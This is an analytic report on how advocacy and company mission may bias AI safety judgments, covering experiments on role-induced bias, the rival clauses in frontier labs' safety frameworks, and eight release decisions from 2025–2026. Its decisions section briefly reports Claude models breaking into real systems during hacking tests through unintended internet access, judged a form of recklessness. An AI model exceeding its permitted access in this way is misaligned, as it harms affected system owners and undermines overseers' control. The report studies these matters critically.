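The true effect may be larger. The cases were hypothetical, the auditors had nobody to answer to, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. The consent form was also titled "Auditor independence and bias". Auditors this wary of bias might have shown less of it than usual.

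But the result is also statistically fragile, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the paper reports a probability of 8% for them and a test statistic that implies about 5%, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. The approval rates are more reliable, and they suggest a modest bias.

Tax advisers have a role closer to the safety lead's. Under American professional standards they are advocates for their clients, but they still have to judge how well the law supports a client's position. Cloyd and Spilker (1999), in *The Influence of Client Preferences on Tax Professionals' Search for Judicial Precedents*, asked tax professionals to research a disputed question. The professionals concentrated on court cases that favoured the client, which made them too optimistic about the client's chances. A safety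 team that double-checks only its alarming results risks becoming too optimistic in the same way.

The later evidence is inconsistent. Cloyd, Spilker and Wood (2012), in *The Effects of Supervisory Advice on Tax Professionals' Information Search Behaviors*, studied 83 experienced professionals and found the pattern they expected when the client had made a loss, but not when the client had made a gain. Professionals whose searches were more one-sided saw more support for the client's position, and those who saw more support recommended the position more strongly. *The Role Of Client Advocacy In The Development Of Tax Professionals' Advice* says that earlier studies of the advocate's role had mixed results.

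### Loyalty without money

The accountants' code separates self-interest from advocacy, and Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's second experiment is a fairly direct test of whether advocacy can distort judgment by itself. They recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers to play the buyer or seller of an invented company, or an adviser to one of them. After advising their clients, each adviser wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Advisers earned a bonus if their valuation came close to the figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million.

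The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers received a share of their client's gains, some hoped for more work from the client, and some got a flat fee of $9. The type of payment had no detectable effect on the private valuations. Even advisers on a flat fee valued the company in their clients' favour, though they could only lose by it.

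Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to someone with a known preference influenced the advisers more than money did. With only 56 advisers in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money, but it does show that the lean can appear without a financial reason. In a third experiment, every adviser got a flat fee, and some spent a few minutes getting to know their client while others never met theirs. The lean appeared again, and getting to know the client did not clearly increase it.

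This suggests that the safety lead would still be somewhat biased after selling the shares. But the advisers believed in no cause, so they may not have been reasoning from a motive at all. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour that side, as Engel and Glöckner pointed out in *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (2013). People may build a coherent story around their starting position and then find it hard to revise. A safety lead who has spent weeks drafting the case for release could have this problem without caring much who wins the race.

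The people in these experiments underestimated their own bias. In the second experiment, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of the advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

Murrie's experts reacted similarly when they saw how their scores compared. Those in public jobs expected private practitioners to be biased, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed experienced colleagues. Babcock's team found that people who had learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but thought themselves immune. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers an explanation called "moral seduction theory", which holds that professionals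 are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Shaya Zarkesh's statement that he saw his own motivated reasoning only after leaving Anthropic fits this theory well. The theory also implies that a safety lead's sincere denial of bias is very weak evidence that the lead is unbiased.

### Does a good cause make it worse?

The closest research, which is on cheating, mildly suggests that someone who wants to protect the world would be less careful with evidence than someone who wants a bonus. *Cheating more when the spoils are split* (Wiltermuth, 2011) reports four experiments in which people could exaggerate their performance on a task for money. They did so more often when they shared the gains with another person, even an anonymous stranger, than when they kept everything. In three of the experiments, sharing the gains also made the exaggeration seem less unethical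 to them.

Since 2021, journals have retracted several well-known papers on dishonesty because of doubts about their data, so any single study in this field deserves less trust than usual. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combines results from almost 11,000 participants in experiments where people could lie together. Participants lied more when their partners did, when lying hurt no third party, and as a task went on.

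The finding about third parties makes it hard to predict how a safety team would behave. A believer in the mission rationale thinks a favourable safety result helps everyone, but if the result is wrong, outsiders get hurt. The participants also knew they were lying, whereas a safety lead who reads a transcript generously may not know that anything is wrong. These studies therefore show only that a benefit to others can make people more comfortable with bending a rule.

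Moral licensing would be a second way for a good cause to lead to harm. The theory is that people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. This resembles Ben Thompson's criticism of Anthropic. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and estimated an effect size of 0.31. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, and the same three researchers had already failed three times to replicate a prominent result. When Kuper and Bott corrected for publication bias in 2019, one method reduced the estimate to about 0.18 and the other to roughly zero.

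A newer review by Rotella and colleagues (2025), *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 111 experiments and found an effect of about 0.6 when someone had watched the good deed, but only about 0.1 when nobody had. Any remaining licensing effect may therefore have more to do with reputation than with conscience. This gives little support to the idea that safety leads lower their standards because they privately see themselves as some of the careful people. However, most of these experiments used one small good deed, and nobody has tested the effect of working for years at a company that sees itself as the responsible one.

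The mission rationale most resembles what economists call the replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will". In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested whether people behave more selfishly when another participant could step in and take the same profit if they refused. In a 2017 version of the paper, they reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish act, but did when no such norm existed. In the published version, they say only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

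If this holds for AI companies, the excuse should have little effect on whether people falsify test results, because everyone agrees that doing so is wrong. There is no similar agreement about how generously to read a disputed transcript or how many rounds of testing are enough, so people could use the excuse in those decisions without breaking any rule their colleagues would recognise.

Competition may strengthen the excuse. In an experiment that Giorgia Romagnoli of the University of Amsterdam presented at the University of Bologna, she and her co-authors compared two kinds of market. In one, each person could trade only one unit of a good. In the other, people could trade several, so if one person refused a trade on moral grounds, someone else could more easily make it. Moral restraint disappeared in the markets with several units, mainly because people reasoned that others would trade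 anyway. Participants also came to underestimate how moral others were. Zarkesh thinks that people at Anthropic have an incentive to make the same mistake about OpenAI.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result of a famous experiment that seemed to show markets eroding moral values, but their further tests found that repeating the decision caused the apparent erosion. The replacement experiments also mostly study people who want something for themselves. A believer in the mission rationale expects the replacement to be worse, as the older chemist told George his would be, and that is a better reason to go ahead than just knowing that someone else will. None of these experiments tests whether people exaggerate how much worse the replacement would be.

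### From students and auditors to safety staff

Some of the experiments include a neutral benchmark, so they can show how far the lower side's answer falls below it.

| Experiment and what people judged | Higher side | Neutral benchmark | Lower side | Correction the lower side needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann: share predicting a government win | 50% | 40% (students acting as judges) | 20% | × 2.0 |
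| Moore and colleagues, second experiment: company's value | $17.6m | $14m (professors) | $9.8m | × 1.4 |
| Moore and colleagues, third experiment: company's value | $16.5m | $14m (professors) | $11.3m | × 1.2 |
| Otzipka and Volbert: credibility out of 100 | 27 | 28 (experts for the court) | 20 | × 1.4 |

By this rough measure, doubling the safety lead's estimate is harsh but not absurd. Only Spamann's result reaches a factor of two, and it counts how many students expected a win instead of averaging the probabilities they gave. The other three results suggest that raising the estimate by about a quarter to a half would usually be enough. If the limit is 4%, an estimate of 2.5% would stay under it after that smaller correction but exceed it if doubled. None of the experiments involved a small chance of catastrophe, though, and people may find it easier to persuade themselves that a 3% risk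 is 1.5% than to halve the price of a company.

Most participants spent an hour or less working alone on an invented problem, with a few dollars at stake. Safety staff work for months, have specialist training, follow written procedures and have colleagues who look for mistakes. These differences could reduce the bias. Murrie found that allegiance had less effect on the more standardised instrument, which is some evidence that written rules help.

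Review by colleagues may do less to correct bias than one would hope. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to answer to someone with a known preference moved their judgments towards it. Auditors who felt accountable to the client were more likely to issue a favourable report than auditors who felt accountable to others in their own firm. Reviewers inside an AI company would provide a real check if they wanted only an accurate answer, but if they are all known to want the company to stay at the frontier, their scrutiny could bias judgments further towards that goal.

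High stakes could also push judgments in either direction. *The Effects of Exposure to Practice Risk on Tax Professionals' Judgements* found that tax professionals recommended an aggressive position less strongly when the client posed a risk to them, even though the transactions were identical. Fear of the consequences made them more careful, partly by changing how they weighed the evidence. Safety staff who fear the technology might overrate a danger in the same way. No experiment shows whether that fear or the wish to lead would have the stronger effect in a borderline case.

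The students and advisers also got their side by chance and gave it up within hours, whereas many safety staff chose theirs and have built careers on it. A chosen side would probably bias judgment more, but this is difficult to prove because nobody can randomly assign convictions. The closest evidence is a 1954 study by Hastorf and Cantril, which Babcock and colleagues describe. It found that among Princeton and Dartmouth students who had watched a rough football game between their universities, each team's supporters counted fewer of its fouls than the other team's supporters did. The students cared who won, although they had no money at stake and no role to play.

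Outsiders can also misjudge evidence because they favour one side. In Moore's experiments, buyers' and sellers' advisers missed the professors' figure in opposite directions. A campaigner who wants AI development to stop, or an evaluator who left an AI company to hold the industry to account, is as committed to a side as an employee who wants the company to lead. Such people can be expected to read a disputed transcript as more alarming than it is, so replacing an employee with a critic may only change the direction of the error. They can resist this bias, as METR seems to have done when it criticised Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 but still agreed that the risk was very low.

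No published experiment appears to have tested AI safety staff for this kind of bias, for example by giving safety researchers the same transcripts and telling half of them that the model was their own company's and the other half that it was a rival's. We can only infer how they would judge evidence from studies of lawyers, psychologists, auditors and students. Those studies suggest that safety staff would show a modest bias in borderline cases and mostly fail to notice it, and they give no good reason to expect that sincere concern for the world would prevent it.

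The rules partly determine how much that lean can affect a judgment. A safety framework that states in advance what a test result means leaves less for the reader to interpret, much as the Static-99R does. But several frameworks contain a provision that leads the reader to think about rivals.

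## When do companies' safety rules let rivals' conduct count?

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft each contain a rival clause, a provision that lets competitors' conduct change what the company requires of itself. A company can use such a clause to release a model with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise require, or to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse.

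The three leading developers mostly leave rivals out when they first judge what a model can do. OpenAI asks whether a model would give a novice meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic judges help with novel weapons against a baseline such as a world with only the best models of 2023. Because these baselines exclude current models, a rival's new release can't make a dangerous model count as harmless. Rivals matter at the next step, when the company decides which safeguards the model needs and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

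### Safer than the rival, or only level with it

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model opens a new kind of route. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that such a release has happened, it may lower its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

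- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to prove it.

No outsider has to agree that OpenAI has met them.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A rival's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement, so the three conditions would not apply.

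These rules date from April 2025 and may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought its framework no longer fit the systems it was building. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on September 1, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking. The rewrite was apparently still unfinished four weeks later, when OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for its newer training practices.

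Google DeepMind's clause is looser. When the company assesses the risk that people will misuse a model, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few protections, the company considers the risk added by its own release "likely low". It doesn't list this factor for models that could speed up or automate AI research, where part of the danger is that the model itself acts against its makers. That distinction makes sense because a rival's unsafe model doesn't stop Google's from causing harm.

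Google DeepMind may also accept its protections against theft of a model if they match those on other models with similar capabilities, whereas OpenAI has to remain more protective than the rival it cites. At Google DeepMind, an "appropriate governance function", which the company doesn't identify, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, calls the governance section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

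Microsoft is another of the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under its 2025 framework, assessors consider how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This comparison is a normal part of the assessment and doesn't require a rival to have behaved recklessly. Executives make the decision. Microsoft promises to publish the model's risk classification, and to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce.

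### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic once made a similar promise. Its first policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which required stricter protections for models with more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities exceeded what its safety procedures could handle. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments.

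Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but gave the company more discretion in applying it. Anthropic dropped some specific testing rules, including a sixfold safety buffer, because it thought the science of testing was too immature for precise numbers. Its staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, rather than rely on tests chosen in advance.

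Anthropic also widened the exception from rogue states to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the American government to regulate. This provision was still in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025.

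On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI call the policy's most significant update yet. They explain that the old policy set out the protections needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it couldn't provide them. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

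Anthropic justified this with the mission rationale, framed as a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told Time more bluntly that stopping training wouldn't have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

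Anthropic acknowledges that no careful developer has yet had to pause while others kept going, but thinks this is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise before finding out how rivals would respond to a pause. It could have kept a weaker promise, such as the conditional pause Geoffrey Irving later proposed, in which a company stops first and resumes if nobody follows.

People disagree about how much changed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argues that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional, so making it conditional was a "massive" change. The commenter is wrong on one detail, because the provision about competitors made the old promise conditional. But that provision was an exception that someone had to invoke, and Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger. By default, Anthropic now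 makes no promise to pause alone, so the commenter is right about the size of the change.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead make arguments that it finds reasonable. He still appreciates the honesty, because he says openly breaking a commitment now has more integrity than silently breaking it later. That fairly defends the announcement, but it doesn't show that the new policy is safer than keeping the commitment would have been.

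### What Anthropic requires now

In April 2026, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make a model safer.

The current rival clause, in version 3.4, applies when Anthropic both finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by a "marginal risk analysis". This is an argument that its own models look less risky when considered alongside the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes the first premise of the mission rationale, that someone will build powerful AI whatever the company does.

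Anthropic must then explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what benefits it expects from going ahead. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, whatever its competitors are doing.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only if the comparison with rivals plays a "major role" in the decision, and Anthropic doesn't define "major". A comparison that plays a smaller role would require disclosure but not their approval.

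Rivals' conduct can also make Anthropic's obligations stricter. If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, though this doesn't necessarily require a delay. Two other commitments can require one, but they apply only to models past the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles Scott Alexander's Plan C, in which careful companies use their lead to work on safety. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful, it must reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, and delay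 until it does.

Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would set Anthropic back most in such a race, and the mission rationale is also most persuasive there. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to delay until it matches the careful ones.

| Company | What lets rivals count | Who decides | What it must disclose | Limit that remains |
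|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Its own leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The change, and proof that it is still more protective than the rival | No meaningful increase in overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | Similar public models have weaker protections | An unnamed governance function | Nothing specific to rivals | Remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
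| Anthropic | Industry-wide risk is high and its case rests partly on a comparison | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus board and Trust if the comparison is "major" | The comparison, its role, the expected benefits and advocacy efforts | No fixed limit; it must explain why benefits justify risks |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, are part of the assessment | Executives | The model's risk classification | A pause if it can't sufficiently reduce a risk |

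None of the four companies sets a numerical limit on risk. OpenAI comes closest to a firm stop at the Critical level, where it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI writes that specification itself, and its clause on rivals' conduct also covers Critical models.

### One careless release under two frameworks

Suppose a rival releases, without safeguards, a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. This raises the chance of a severe attack in the coming year from 1% to 5%. The safety lead's company is considering releasing an equally capable model with safeguards that most attackers could get around, which would raise the chance from 5% to 5.3%. Without the rival's model, the same release would have raised it from 1% to 5%.

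The company's release now adds 0.3 percentage points instead of 4. Under the earlier decision rule, with a limit of 2%, the rival's carelessness would lead the company to go ahead instead of waiting.

At OpenAI, the finding about the model's ability would stand, because OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021. Staff would then have to confirm that the rival's model was as dangerous as it seemed and lacked comparable safeguards, which they could do fairly well by testing the public version. Next, they would have to decide whether a rise from 5% to 5.3% meaningfully increased overall risk. OpenAI gives no numerical threshold, and people could reasonably disagree, since the increase is small compared with the existing danger but might still mean thousands of deaths.

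If OpenAI decided that the increase was not meaningful, it would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards and show that they were still stronger than the rival's. The second requirement would protect the public well if the rival were only slightly careless. Here the rival has no safeguards, so the requirement would offer hardly any protection, because a basic filter would satisfy it.

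At Google DeepMind, the model would also count as dangerous. The company would have to write a safety case, in which it could point out that a public model with the same ability had weaker protections. Its framework supports the conclusion that the added risk is probably low. If the governance function agreed, the company could release the model without announcing that a rival had influenced the decision.

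Google DeepMind aims to tell governments when a model with a critical capability poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". But staff who had just concluded that their release added little risk might not think the model met this description.

Anthropic is stricter in this case. It lists its protections against ordinary chemical and biological weapons among the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. Under the policy, a rival's carelessness would therefore not justify weakening them.

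### Is added risk the right standard?

The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards on one company's model prevent few attacks if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Such safeguards can also block legitimate researchers. Google DeepMind says some of its own protections do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. If a company withholds its model altogether, some ordinary customers may go to a rival with no safeguards, which helps that rival grow.

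A written clause is also better than an unwritten exception. People inside a company will think about a careless rival whether or not the rules mention one, and if the rules forbid taking the rival's conduct into account, staff may look for some other reason to go ahead. When the rules allow it under conditions, outsiders can at least see which argument the company used and check whether the rival's model is as dangerous as the company believes.

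The case against counting rivals' conduct is that many releases can each add little risk but together add a lot. In the example, either model alone raises the chance of an attack by 4 percentage points, and the two together raise it by 4.3. If each company takes the other's model as given, each counts only 0.3 points as its own. Their estimates then add up to 0.6 points, and neither company counts the remaining 3.7.

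Defenders of the rule could reply that this only describes companies deciding at the same time, whereas in the example the careless rival went first and is responsible for most of the harm. They would be right about the blame, but the rule would then depend on treating the first release as permanent. The rival might add safeguards next month, or a government might order it to withdraw the model. Either step would achieve much less once a second company had released a similar model with weak protections.

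One company's use of its exception can also lead another to use its own. Suppose company A cites a careless developer and cuts the share of dangerous requests it blocks from 95% to 70%. Company B might never have cited that developer, whose model few people use. But now A, a respected competitor, also lacks safeguards comparable to B's, so B cites A and cuts its own share to 75%. If all companies had OpenAI's clause, each would have to stay more protective than the rival it cited, which would limit the decline. But the clause wouldn't require anyone to return to 95%, because OpenAI doesn't say when a company must restore safeguards it has lowered.

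OpenAI included that condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but its clause still drew criticism. The announcement said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line and cited a statement by Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The next sentence of the announcement listed the conditions, so the line looks worse alone than in context. The critics still have a point, because every condition depends on OpenAI's own judgment.

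Added risk correctly measures what a single release changes, but it is a poor standard for an industry because every company can meet it while the total danger keeps rising. Anthropic's promise to report high absolute risk even when its own share is small partly addresses this problem. Readers of its reports should be able to see both the 5.3% total and the 0.3-point increase. But reporting a danger doesn't limit it, and Anthropic doesn't say how high the total could go before it would stop.

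### Why a written clause doesn't remove the bias

A clause about rivals' conduct lets a company raise its risk limit openly, which is the honest way to account for a careless competitor. But it doesn't stop the safety lead from interpreting the evidence leniently before anyone invokes the clause.

OpenAI's clause may even give the lead a reason to read the evidence leniently. Suppose an honest reading puts the model over the threshold. To go ahead with lighter safeguards under the clause, the company must investigate the rival, announce publicly that it is lowering its protections, and defend that decision. The company avoids all of this if the lead reads a few disputed transcripts more leniently and the model stays below the threshold. A lenient reading saves more trouble when the conditions are more demanding.

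Anthropic's extra approval requirement creates a similar temptation, because staff can avoid a vote by the board and the Trust if they describe the comparison with rivals as one consideration among several rather than a major reason. They can do this without lying, since people can honestly disagree about how major a reason is.

The clauses also require companies to judge how careless their rivals are, and the mission rationale can bias that judgment. OpenAI relies on public evidence of other companies' safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Shaya Zarkesh described an incentive at Anthropic to think badly of competitors, and under these clauses a low opinion of a competitor can directly affect how the rules apply. At OpenAI, it makes the trigger easier to meet, although the requirement for rigorous confirmation should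 help limit the bias.

At Anthropic, the burden of proof makes the problem worse. The company must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, or "strong evidence" that every relevant competitor is careful. When the evidence is ambiguous, Anthropic can keep going without anyone having to prove that a rival is dangerous. An employee who distrusts OpenAI can therefore justify continuing by remaining unconvinced by its assurances, without exaggerating its faults.

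The frameworks don't clearly separate judgments about a company's own model from judgments about its rivals. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the model's ability, its safeguards and the risk from rivals' models in the same decision. Google DeepMind lists the effectiveness of its own protections and the weakness of other companies' protections as factors in the same assessment. In the lawsuit experiments, people were more biased when they knew their side before they read the case. This suggests that knowing about the rival beforehand could affect how safety staff read test results, though nobody has tested this on them.

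Once a company invokes its clause on rivals' conduct, outsiders can test the rival's public model and dispute the comparison. They have much less evidence to examine if the company never invokes it. Rivals may have had no influence on the decision, or they may have influenced how staff interpreted the results, so that the company never needed the clause.

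## What do the decisions made so far show?

Companies' decisions are better evidence of their judgment than their frameworks are, though companies rarely explain their reasoning in full. The eight cases below, seven from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, are among the best documented.

| Decision | What the evidence said | What rivals were doing | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests could no longer rule out serious help with weapons | Selling models of similar ability | Released it with stronger safeguards, as a precaution |
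| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Most tests at their ceiling; 16 employees surveyed | Competing closely | Found it below the automated-research threshold, because staff did not think it could replace a junior researcher |
| Mythos-class models, February to June 2026 | A large jump in ability, including hacking | Several months behind, by Amodei's estimate | Withheld general access, to limit misuse |
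| Automated research, August 2026 | AI was speeding up progress by just under the limit of 2 | OpenAI was preparing to release Astra | Found that the pace had not yet doubled |
| Letter to Congress, 2026 | Claude had broken into real systems | Dealing with similar break-ins | Blamed a misconfiguration, then walked this back |
| Data storage for Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Some users were getting around the safeguards | Competing for the same business customers | Announced 30-day storage to catch them, then dropped it |
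| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | Anthropic was bringing out Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI cancelled it for missing its safety standard |
| Anthropic's next training run, autumn 2026 | No single test result, but growing worry about the pace of AI | A few months behind at most | Delayed the start by at least six weeks |

Four of these decisions look biased toward proceeding, and four look cautious. The even split means little, because companies chose which decisions to disclose and critics chose which to complain about.

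### One kind of doubt, two defaults

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established this. It turned on stronger safeguards as a precaution. Nine months later, it had a similar doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automated research. This time it found that the model was below the threshold, even though the evidence was again inconclusive.

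Anthropic based the second finding mainly on its survey of 16 employees, and the survey's wording leaned toward a negative answer. Anthropic named the safety level at stake in the title, told staff in the opening that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" that level, and used the most important table to ask about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this framing a minor flaw that might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

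METR objected more strongly to what Anthropic had set out to show. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI ran and analysed all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic also hadn't explained why a model's ability in AI research should give early warning of its ability in other dangerous fields. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five main claims it examined. It still agreed with four of the five, and was uncertain only about whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

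METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion better than it supports the decision. When METR published its review on May 8, customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months. METR relied partly on nothing alarming having happened in that time, which Anthropic couldn't have known in February. But Anthropic may have had better grounds than it published. In correspondence, it gave METR an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR considered meaningful further evidence that the risk was low.

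The change of default could mean that Anthropic had become more eager to stay ahead, but being cautious also meant giving up more than it had before. In 2025 Anthropic had the stronger safeguards ready and released Opus 4 with them without delay, though it had to pay for extra screening and blocked some legitimate users. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent. By contrast, a finding that Opus 4.6 could automate research would have raised the question of whether to keep going at all. Anthropic did make that finding matter less by writing the report on sabotage risk that a model over the threshold would have needed.

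### Just under two

The August 2026 finding on automated research was closer to the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the speedup named in the threshold.

METR also read a private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

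Anthropic had a reason to prefer "less than two", because crossing the threshold could have triggered a full outside review and Anthropic's conditional commitments to delay. But on August 12, two days before publishing the report, Anthropic began giving METR unusually deep access to its internal data, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would be very unlikely to do.

The estimate was also more alarming than outsiders expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside Anthropic, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the mission rationale lowered Anthropic's estimate, the result was still far above what independent experts would have guessed. But a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to hide fast research progress, so investors may have made a high figure easier to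 publish.

By November, Anthropic was telling those investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes this line from Anthropic's share filing and argues that the company has already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she was giving her own opinion and did not take part in METR's assessment, which called a crossing only plausible.

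Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. The threshold compares today's pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. METR's main public figure compares the year ending in October 2026 with the previous year, when AI was arguably already helping. People who want the answer to be "not yet" and people who want it to be "already" can both find honest reasons in the definition.

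### The letter and the data policy

Critics often cite two other decisions as signs of bias, although neither was a risk determination. The first was a letter to Congress about the break-ins during hacking tests. According to Nathan Calvin's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back.

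The misconfiguration was real. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through old tests. But in its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' recklessness to be a form of misalignment. Both accounts can be true, since a model can be reckless without having a hidden goal, but the letter gave lawmakers only the more comfortable account.

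Of the eight cases, this is the closest to the original accounting meaning of an advocacy threat, because it concerns what a company's staff told outsiders on its behalf. Belief in the mission could explain what they said, but so could an ordinary wish to look good to lawmakers a few months before a share offering.

The second decision was Anthropic's reversal of its data-storage policy, which Zarkesh, a former employee, blamed on competition. Revenue explains the reversal more directly than the mission does, because the people who would have objected to the storage were paying customers. The mission explains it only if we also assume that staff worried about where those customers would go instead.

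### What the cautious decisions cost

Amodei cites the delay of Mythos as a major sacrifice. It probably did cost Anthropic a good deal of money, but it is a poor test of the mission rationale because no rival was close behind. Mowshowitz describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles, and Amodei put Anthropic's lead at several months. Someone who sincerely believed in the rationale could therefore have held Mythos back without inner conflict.

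A company that withholds a model from customers gives up sales, but its own research can still benefit from using the model. Anthropic wrote in its February *Risk Report* that it deploys its frontier models internally before releasing them. The August report covers a still stronger model, called Model 2, which Anthropic planned to keep for internal use only. Mowshowitz thinks it was probably the best model in the world at the time. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

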